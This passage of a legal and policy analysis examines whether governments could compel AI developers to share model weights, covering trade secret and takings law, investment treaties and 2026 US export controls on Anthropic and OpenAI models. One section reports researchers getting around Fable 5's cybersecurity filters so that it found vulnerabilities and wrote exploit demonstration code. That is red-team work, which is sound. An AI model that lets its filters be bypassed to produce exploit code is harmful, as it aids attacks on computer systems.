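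An order to share model weights would also have to go much further than the one against Microsoft, which gave competitors the information they needed to connect their servers to Windows but not a copy of Windows. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to let outside software work with a model through an API, which is a form of user access.

Appeals could also delay sharing. Microsoft had to begin disclosing while its appeal was pending because it could not show irreparable harm. A developer ordered to give its weights to a foreign government could show this much more easily, since winning the appeal would not get the copies back. A court would have good reason to suspend the order until the case was over, and by then the model might be several years old.

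## Property rights and the cost of compulsion

Even a government with clear authority over a developer would have to respect the developer's property rights. In the United States and Europe, a government can generally take private property for a public purpose if it pays compensation. The compensation for a compulsory order therefore depends on which rights protect the model and how much of their value the order would destroy.

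### What the developer owns

Different rights protect different parts of a frontier model.

| What the developer wants to protect | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trade secret law | Protection ends once the weights are public, and competitors may develop similar ones independently |
| Source code | Copyright and secrecy | Competitors can write their own code to do the same job |
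| Training methods | Secrecy, and patents for some techniques | A patent application reveals the technique |
| Access through an API | Contracts with customers | A contract binds only those who agreed to it |

The law is least settled on the weights, which are also the most valuable part. The WTO's TRIPS agreement requires copyright protection for computer programs. But copyright does not extend to "mathematical concepts as such", according to the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*. Weights resemble a program in that a computer needs them to run the model, but they are numbers that no programmer wrote.

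Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, argues that model weights lack the human authorship that US copyright requires. A developer could claim authorship because its engineers chose the data and training settings. That argument seems weak, because the engineers did not choose the weights themselves, but US courts have yet to settle it. If copyright does not apply, trade secrecy is often the only protection left, because patent law excludes abstract ideas and much AI progress comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. The EU also has a separate right that rewards investment in databases, but a file of weights probably does not count as one.

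Whether copyright protects model weights matters most after a leak. Trade secret law would let the developer sue the thief and anyone who knowingly used the stolen weights. Without copyright, the developer might have no claim against somebody who later downloaded them in good faith. A developer ordered to share its weights would therefore depend heavily on every recipient's security.

### TRIPS Article 39

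Article 39 of TRIPS requires WTO members to protect trade secrets, which it calls undisclosed information. The information must meet three conditions, set out in TIPO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights*, a copy from Taiwan's patent office:

- People who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
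- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The weights of a closed model would normally qualify. Their owner must be able to stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using them by dishonest commercial means, such as breaking a contract or persuading someone else to break one. The article does not forbid competitors from reaching the same result through their own work.

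Its third paragraph covers test data that companies must give governments to get approval for medicines and farm chemicals made from new chemical substances. Governments must protect this data from unfair commercial use. They must also keep it confidential unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have made sure that nobody can exploit the data unfairly. The paragraph covers only these products, so neither exception applies to AI, but an AI treaty could use similar wording to let a regulator publish a dangerous test result.

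It is unclear whether a compulsory transfer of weights would breach Article 39. The article mainly covers dishonest business conduct, and an official who follows a published law is arguably not acting dishonestly. A developer would answer that the protection means little if a government can give the secret to a competitor. Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who works on access to medicines, argued in a WTO talk that any review of TRIPS should start from its objectives, which include the transfer of technology ('t Hoen (2025), in *Non-disclosed information and trade secrets*). Her argument could help defend a national disclosure law, but a general objective does not empower anyone to order a transfer.

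TRIPS has rules for the compulsory licensing of patents but none for trade secrets, probably in part because secrets are harder to license. A patent is already public, so an official can license it by giving permission. To license a secret, the official must make the owner reveal it and then check that nothing is missing, which took the European Commission more than three years with Microsoft. The official also cannot easily limit the licence to one country or a few years, since the recipient will still know the secret when the licence expires. Governments may also have felt less need for such licences because trade secret law never gave the owner a monopoly on the idea.

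### Monsanto's data

The leading American case on trade secrets and government is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). A company that wanted to sell a pesticide in the United States had to register it and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. In 1978 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) use one company's data to assess another company's application, and disclose much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that this was a taking of its property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation".

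The Court agreed that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment. Their value lies in keeping competitors out, so an owner whose secret others are free to use has lost the property, even if it still has its own copy. (Musser notes that patents may have weaker constitutional protection, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that owners could not bring a takings claim when the government infringed their patents.)

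The Court then asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | Legal position at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide law had no rule on disclosing safety data, though a general law made unauthorised leaks by officials a crime | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use | A taking if the EPA broke the guarantee and the company did not get adequate compensation |
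| From 1 October 1978 | Companies knew that the EPA could use the data for other applicants after a set period and disclose much of it | No taking |

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. She could not see why a guarantee in the pesticide law created an expectation of secrecy when a criminal law against leaks did not. She also distinguished publication from use inside the agency, which might help Monsanto's American competitors but would not affect the company's position in foreign markets.

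The Court allowed the post-1978 rules because Monsanto knew the terms and could choose whether to give up some secrecy for the right to sell in the United States. The terms also had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and pesticides had long been a matter of public concern. Monsanto had kept submitting data after the law changed.

By the same reasoning, Congress could require future AI developers to accept testing as a condition of selling their models. Its legal position would be weaker if it changed the rules afterwards. If a developer gave the government information under a promise of secrecy, and the government then shared it with other countries under a new law, the developer could claim that the government had broken its guarantee, as Monsanto did for its 1972–1978 data.

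The Court also refused to block the pesticide law. An owner can claim compensation from the US government under the Tucker Act, and the government does not have to pay before it takes the property. An American developer that relied only on the Fifth Amendment might therefore have to hand over its weights before the amount of compensation was settled.

### Sharing pesticide data for a fee

The pesticide law is a useful precedent because it made companies share valuable information and set up a way to pay for it. Under the 1978 rules described in the Monsanto decision, the system worked as follows:

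1. For ten years after a pesticide with a new active ingredient was registered, nobody else could rely on the data behind it without the owner's permission.
2. For other data, and for that data once the ten years were over, a later applicant could rely on it if the applicant offered to pay. This right to payment ended 15 years after the owner had submitted the data.
3. If the two companies had not agreed on the terms within 90 days, either could start binding arbitration. The arbitrator came from a list kept by the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service.
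4. The arbitrator's decision was final unless there had been fraud or misrepresentation. A data owner that refused to take part lost its right to payment.

In an early case, arbitrators gave the chemical company Stauffer half of its direct testing costs, plus a share of a competitor's sales until 1992. The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration system in 1985. An AI treaty could also combine a fixed payment with a royalty.

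The later applicant did not need to see the original data, because the EPA could look up the earlier studies itself. The law generally kept manufacturing processes out of public disclosures and barred the EPA from disclosing data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Congress was thus willing to make companies share safety data at home but was much more cautious about helping foreign competitors.

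The closest equivalent for AI would be to let a small company that builds a product on an existing model rely on the developer's safety tests. The company would pay the developer a fee and save the cost of repeating the tests. Neither the company nor a foreign government would get the model's weights.

### Cigarettes and raisins

Two later cases limited how far governments can rely on the Monsanto decision. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so might reduce public health risks and the attorney general decided that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies sued because competitors could use the lists to help copy their products.

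The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law by two votes to one in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Judge Juan Torruella weighed three factors that American courts often use in takings cases: the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. He thought the potential loss was tremendous because brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. Other governments had not published complete lists for each brand, so the companies could reasonably expect theirs to stay secret. Musser explains that the second judge in the majority took the simpler view that publishing a trade secret is always a taking because it destroys all the secret's value.

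The court struck down the law even though the companies could have avoided disclosure by leaving Massachusetts. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), it held that the state had offered them no substantial benefit in return for their secrets, and that being allowed to sell a legal product was not enough.

The Supreme Court took a similar position in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The government could require raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, without payment, to keep prices stable. It demanded 47% of the crop in 2002–03 and 30% the next year. Marvin and Laura Horne refused to hand any over, and the government fined them more than $680,000. Eight of the nine justices found that the demand was a taking, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

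The government argued that growers who disliked the rule could plant something else. The Court replied that selling produce was not a special benefit like a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. The government therefore could not make growers give up some of their property without payment as a condition of selling the rest. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, quotes the Court's comparison in *The right to use your property isn't a privilege*.

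A developer would argue that selling an AI model is more like selling raisins than selling pesticide, because American companies already sell models without a federal licence and most customers use them for ordinary work. The government would have a stronger case for a model that can help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid, because it could reasonably treat permission to sell such a model as a licence for a hazardous product.

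Even then, the condition would have to serve the purpose of the licence. Testing clearly serves safety. Giving the weights to 40 governments would spread the benefits of AI, but it would not make the model safer to sell in the United States, and the extra copies could make it more dangerous. Musser adds that some lawyers object to any licence that requires a company to give up its trade secrets, so even a carefully designed law might face a challenge.

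### The xAI case

The first AI case to test these arguments concerns much less sensitive information. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the state was taking its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that dataset details could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their descriptions without apparent difficulty.

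The appeals judges also seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI's strongest argument may be that the law also covers models released before it was passed. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks this could strengthen a takings claim because developers of those models had no warning. A victory for California would make it easier to require general descriptions, but it would not settle whether a state could demand the weights.

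### Inspection, service and handover

An order to admit an inspector is the easiest kind to defend. Texas collected much the same ingredient lists from tobacco companies as Massachusetts did but kept trade secrets confidential, and the companies never challenged its law. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not let union organisers onto farms without paying the owners, but it said that health and safety inspections required for a permit would generally not be takings. An AI developer might still have a claim if an evaluator leaked its secrets or used them to help a competitor.

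The legality of an order requiring AI developers to serve customers would depend mainly on the price they could charge. American governments have long required railways and electricity companies to serve the public at regulated prices, as long as those prices allow a reasonable return. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 went further and made established local telephone companies lease parts of their networks to competitors. In 2002, the Supreme Court upheld the method for setting the lease prices. However, those companies had inherited local monopolies, while AI developers compete with one another.

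Under these precedents, a government could probably require a developer to reserve some computing capacity for foreign users at a price that covered the developer's costs and a fair profit. If the developer had to provide the capacity for free, it could argue that its case resembled the Hornes'. A court might reject that argument because computing time is a service, not a crop, but the government would still take a considerable legal risk by not paying.

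An order to hand over weights would give the developer its strongest claim to compensation. The government could argue that it was only taking a copy and the developer could still use and sell its model, but the same argument failed in the Monsanto case, where the Court called the data's remaining usefulness to the company irrelevant. American courts have not decided whether copying a secret file counts as physically taking it. If it does, compensation would be automatic, as it was for the raisins. If it does not, the developer would probably still win under the more flexible three-factor test if the recipients could use the model commercially.

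The loss would be much smaller if an evaluator received a copy only for testing and kept it secure. Such a transfer might not be a taking at all, although a court would probably ask why the evaluator could not run the tests on the developer's servers.

### The European position

Article 17 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects lawfully acquired possessions. The EU and its member states, when they apply EU law, may deprive someone of property only in the public interest, under conditions set by law, and with "fair compensation being paid in good time". They may also regulate the use of property if the general interest requires it, sometimes without compensation. The article also protects intellectual property.

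It is not clear how fully this covers trade secrets. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 does not create an exclusive right in secret information, and it allows laws that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. The Charter also protects the freedom to run a business, so a developer would have a second argument if its weights did not count as property.

The EU's Court of Justice has been fairly tolerant of small-scale compulsory access. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches to let competitors use short extracts in news programmes. The competitors had to pay only the extra cost of providing access, which in that case was nothing. Sky could not rely on Article 17 because it had bought the rights after the EU introduced the rule. As in the Monsanto case, the company had a weaker claim because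 it had invested after a clear warning.

The EU could therefore probably defend the AI Act's rules on evaluator access, and perhaps an order to serve customers at a fair price. Compelling a company to share a copy of its weights goes much further than compelling access to a short extract from a football match, so the EU would have to show that it needed the copy, that no milder measure would work, and that the compensation was fair.

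### Claims by foreign investors

A foreign developer might also have a claim under an investment treaty. Governments sign these treaties to reassure each other's companies. A typical treaty requires a government to compensate foreign investors for expropriation and allows them to take it to international arbitration instead of relying on local courts. Many treaties count intellectual property as an investment.

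An American developer with a subsidiary abroad might bring a claim if the host country seized its model weights, provided that country had a suitable investment treaty with the United States. The United States has no investment treaty with China. The developer could not normally use such a treaty against its own government, but its foreign shareholders might be able to if their own country had a treaty with the United States, as Singapore does.

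Many treaties exempt compulsory patent licences that comply with TRIPS from their expropriation rules. A forced transfer of a trade secret probably would not qualify for this exemption, since TRIPS has no licensing system for secrets. The 2012 US model treaty also forbids a government to make an investor transfer its technology to someone in that government's territory, with exceptions for competition cases and for disclosure consistent with Article 39 of TRIPS. An order to send weights to an international body in another country might fall outside the ban, but the developer could still claim for expropriation.

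Governments often win these cases when they regulate for public health. In 2016 a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over its rules on cigarette packaging and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. Uruguay had restricted how the company could use its trademarks but had not given them to anyone else. A government that gave a developer's weights to other users would find it harder to call that ordinary regulation.

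### A hypothetical compensation bill

OpenAI's valuation shows how large the compensation could be. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The example below uses the March figure because the later one was only a target.

Suppose that an international regulator makes OpenAI give the weights of its newest model to 40 governments, and that this reduces the company's value by 10%, or about $85 billion. Compensating OpenAI for that loss would cost about 170 times the IAEA's regular annual budget, which is a little over €400 million, or roughly $500 million.

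| Assumed loss of value | Compensation | Equivalent in IAEA regular budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $8.5 billion | 17 years |
| 10% | $85 billion | 170 years |
| 30% | $256 billion | About 510 years |

At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a 10% loss would be $140 billion, or 280 years of the IAEA's budget.

The true figure could be well below 10%. A company's valuation also reflects its staff, its customers and its future models, and one set of weights loses value quickly as better models appear. If the regulator waited until the developer had replaced the model, 1% might be a better guess. But if one of the 40 governments leaked the file, the developer could lose most of its income from that model at once. A court would normally have to estimate the weights' market value at the time of the taking, but it would have few prices to compare because developers rarely sell their best weights.

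If an American law ordered the transfer, the US government would owe the compensation, even though other countries would receive most of the benefit. Under an investment treaty, the country that seized the weights would owe it. The regulator would probably be immune from lawsuits in national courts, and it would have no money beyond what its members gave it. A treaty compelling such transfers would therefore need its own rule for dividing the cost of compensation.

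Members could divide the cost as they do the IAEA's regular budget, of which the United States pays about a quarter. In the 10% example, American taxpayers would owe about $21 billion to give an American company's technology to foreigners, which Congress would be very unlikely to approve. A small country with a 0.1% share would owe $85 million even if it lacked the computers to run the model.

The 40 recipients could instead split the whole bill, paying about $2.1 billion each. At $5 per million tokens, the price in the earlier capacity example, $2.1 billion would buy one country's allowance of 12.5 billion tokens a day for more than 90 years. Most governments would get far better value from paying for user access than from paying for the weights.

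## How home governments can block sharing

Paying for user access works only if the developer is free to sell it. The developer's home government can block the sale with an export control, a rule that bans supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons, or requires a license to do so. In June 2026 the United States used one to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. In September it reportedly asked American developers, without a formal order, to withhold new models from British testers.

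### How an export control applies to a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US Commerce Department to require a licence for exports of goods, software and technology that matter to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. A company that exports without a required licence faces heavy fines, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

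Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens and lawful permanent residents. If BIS controlled a model's weights, the developer would need a licence to let a French engineer on a temporary visa work on them in San Francisco, but not if the engineer had a green card.

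US export controls could block even a cautious inspection. Suppose an international body agrees that a model's weights will never leave the United States, and sends a Norwegian evaluator to study them at the developer's office. Letting her examine the weights would count as an export to Norway, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could refuse the licence.

Refusing the licence would break a treaty only if the United States had joined one that promised such visits, and even then the developer would still need the licence. The developer could also face contradictory laws. The European Commission can fine a company that denies it access to a model sold in the EU, and the United States could prosecute the same company for granting that access. The company would probably be safest withdrawing the model from the EU, which would leave the Commission with little claim to test it.

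BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation.

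### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's filters. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI czar David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker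 ones, could write the same demonstration.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that officials had suggested using an executive order on AI to ban foreign nationals from working on such models, but that the idea never reached a draft. The order President Trump issued on 2 June only asked developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving them to other partners.

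The Commerce Department had not forbidden American customers to use the models, but Anthropic switched off both for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It left its older models running. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Customers also had legal worries, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company's internal tools might send requests to a controlled model automatically, so a foreign employee could use it without logging in to Anthropic's service.

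Two weeks later, the government partly relented, letting Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return first, but only to users it had vetted. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

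Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that his letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

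| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it for general use | Anthropic releases it to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June | The government requires a licence for all foreign persons; Anthropic switches it off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | The government exempts listed organisations and certain foreign employees |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
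| 1 July | Anthropic restores access worldwide | Anthropic confirms that access is back, after saying the day before that it was still discussing wider access for its partners with the government |

The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable's users waited another day for access. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

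The dispute ended with the government gaining better evaluator access. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, technical staff to help with the tests, and significant computing power. Some of this continued cooperation that had begun nearly two years earlier, so not all of it resulted from the order. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no US law required developers to get a model approved before release.

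At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, replied that companies now knew the government had tools "to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). The testing scheme in the June executive order is voluntary, but a developer that stays out of it risks losing its foreign customers.

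### The legal basis and its weak points

The Commerce Department cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

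The second provision is poorly suited to a worldwide ban because it concerns a limited group of countries, whereas the June letter also covered Canadians and Norwegians. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, calls this unprecedented.

In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, questioned the use of the first provision. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler told the July hearing that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences. That explains how BIS handled the "is informed" letter, but it does not fully answer whether the department followed the process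 the Act requires.

The biggest doubt is whether using a model through an API counts as an export, because the customer never sees the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but it had not become law by mid-November. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have the power to control remote access.

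The department could argue that giving customers access to a model releases its technology, because they can use the model's answers to train a competing one. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument unconvincing. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model through its answers probably should not make access a controlled release.

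The case for treating individual answers as exports looks stronger, though it is narrower. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer containing material for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters could not stop them. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters could do this.

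Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for control because they are the technology itself. The US government therefore has its strongest legal case when it blocks technology transfers and its weakest when it blocks access by ordinary users. Its case for blocking evaluators falls in between, and is stronger if they examine the weights than if they only ask the model questions. An order against sending weights to an international body would probably survive a court challenge even if the June order would not have.

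The courts may never rule on the June order. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Until then, the order had its full effect because Anthropic complied, though it disputed the reasons for it. A developer that stood to lose foreign customers and feared criminal penalties would usually do the same.

### GPT-5.6 and the British testers

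The US government has also restricted access without using export controls. On 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government before launch. At the government's request, the developer would at first release them only to a few trusted partners, and it had told the government who they were. Mayer Brown quotes the announcement without naming the developer, but the description fits OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6.

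The developer called this a short-term step and expected a broader release within weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI had said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable. The staged release limited access for Americans as well as foreigners, because only customers in the approved group could use the model. A request like this leaves outsiders little to challenge in court, because the decision is formally the developer's own.

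On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, which had not happened before with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them.

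A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that this had been the policy with "every new frontier model that comes out". The institute had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. American testers may have finished with Astra sooner, but the official's explanation does not make clear what an ally must do to get access or how long it must wait.

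The block did not last long. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute would be able to test models before release. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

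Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its institute is the best-funded public body that regularly tests these models. An international inspectorate with Chinese and Russian staff would find it much harder to get permission from the US government.

### The November rule on computing power

A country that obtained a model's weights would still need chips to run the model, and the United States has tightened its control over those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the new rule on 15 November in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and the rule took effect four days later.

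The rule mainly concerns companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 would reach the limit. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving these companies on that scale.

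Exporters need a US licence to send certain advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is based in the United States. If an international body gave Brazil's government the weights of a frontier model, the US government could still refuse to license the export of the chips needed to run it.

The rule does not cover the ordinary use of a model through an API. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it also applies when someone uses rented computing power to train or supply models for the restricted companies. A large data centre in Malaysia that served a model to Chinese businesses might therefore need American permission.

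BIS faces the same legal doubt here as in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was a service outside the export regulations, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act.

The November rule also rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had already said it would not enforce, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That rule would have required licences for exporting the weights of some advanced models. Without it, companies have less warning of what BIS will restrict, though BIS can still impose restrictions by sending another "is informed" letter.

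The next table shows what each American measure restricted.

| Measure | Access restricted | Who lost it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | User access, and any testing by foreigners | All foreign persons by law; everyone in practice | Licence requirement |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | User access | Everyone outside the approved group | Government request |
| September block on the British institute | Evaluator access before release | The institute | Government request |
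| November chip rule | Computing power, including some used to train or supply models | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries; chip buyers in five more countries need licences | Regulation |

No American developer had offered to transfer weights, so none of these measures stopped a planned transfer. The June order would have covered such a transfer too.

### What governments want

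The US government opposes global governance of AI. In September its representative told the UN Security Council that countries should not shift responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Trump told the UN the same month that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there. A country in that position has an obvious reason to avoid rules its rivals would help write. The administration is also sceptical of regulation at home. When a Republican congressman questioned the agency's policies in July, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

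The United States is more willing to deal with China directly than through a UN body. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported on 25 September. Direct talks suit the United States better because they include the other main home of frontier developers and give no other country a vote. An incident channel also does not require either side to open its models to the other.

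China argues for international limits and close cooperation on safety. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that opposing them helped some major powers try to keep their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that called for helping developing countries gain access to AI. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, 140 countries supported it. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters.

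These proposals appeal to countries that fear depending on American companies, and several leading Chinese developers already publish their models' weights. But neither proposal would let an international body demand a model from a Chinese company. China also has its own export controls. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

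America's allies mainly want access they can rely on. The G7 leaders met in France while both Anthropic models were switched off, and Axios reported that losing the models had hurt the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The privacy association IAPP described calls for more technological sovereignty after the order. Governments that had built the models into their defences would find a promise of continued access useful, but they would still need an alternative in case Washington broke it.

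Britain is trying to get both. It lobbied for the institute's access, and Narayan has argued that the country must develop more of its own technology to gain a greater say. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that draws up "a single set of global principles and standards", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He will have to persuade an American president who opposes limits on the technology and can again ask developers to deny Britain's testers access.

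Many countries without frontier developers want wider access and a say in the rules. In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. 72news.ru, a Russian regional news site, reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it.

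The draft warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI, and calls for wider access for developing countries. It excludes military uses. The United States and the European Union objected, and Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to postpone important decisions. The vote is at best a rough guide to support for sharing technology, because some governments may have objected mainly to the sponsors, or to the draft's claim that the UN should have the central role in discussions of AI.

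The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft resolution in December. Approval would not require any developer or government to supply anything, because such resolutions are recommendations. The draft supports a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, neither of which regulates companies. Even appointing the panel's scientists required a vote earlier in the year, and a UN account of the meeting quotes Mexico's representative as regretting that a vote had been requested.

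### A treaty without the United States and China

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. If the governments behind the Norwegian-Finnish call turned it into a treaty, they could pass laws for developers in their own territory, but almost all the leading developers are elsewhere. Britain, which did not sign the call, is somewhat better placed than most because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But DeepMind's parent company is American, and US export rules can apply to American technology abroad.

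The main home governments would therefore have as much control over AI as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's members have over nuclear exports, and far fewer governments would be needed to block a sale. A developer in San Francisco could truthfully tell the treaty body that it was willing to cooperate but had no export licence.

Supporters of a smaller coalition rightly reply that its members do not need Washington's consent to regulate what companies sell in their own markets. They could adopt the same tests, recognise each other's results, and bar any model that had not passed. The EU already claims the right to examine American models sold in Europe. Most developers would rather accept one common test than lose their customers in a group of rich countries.

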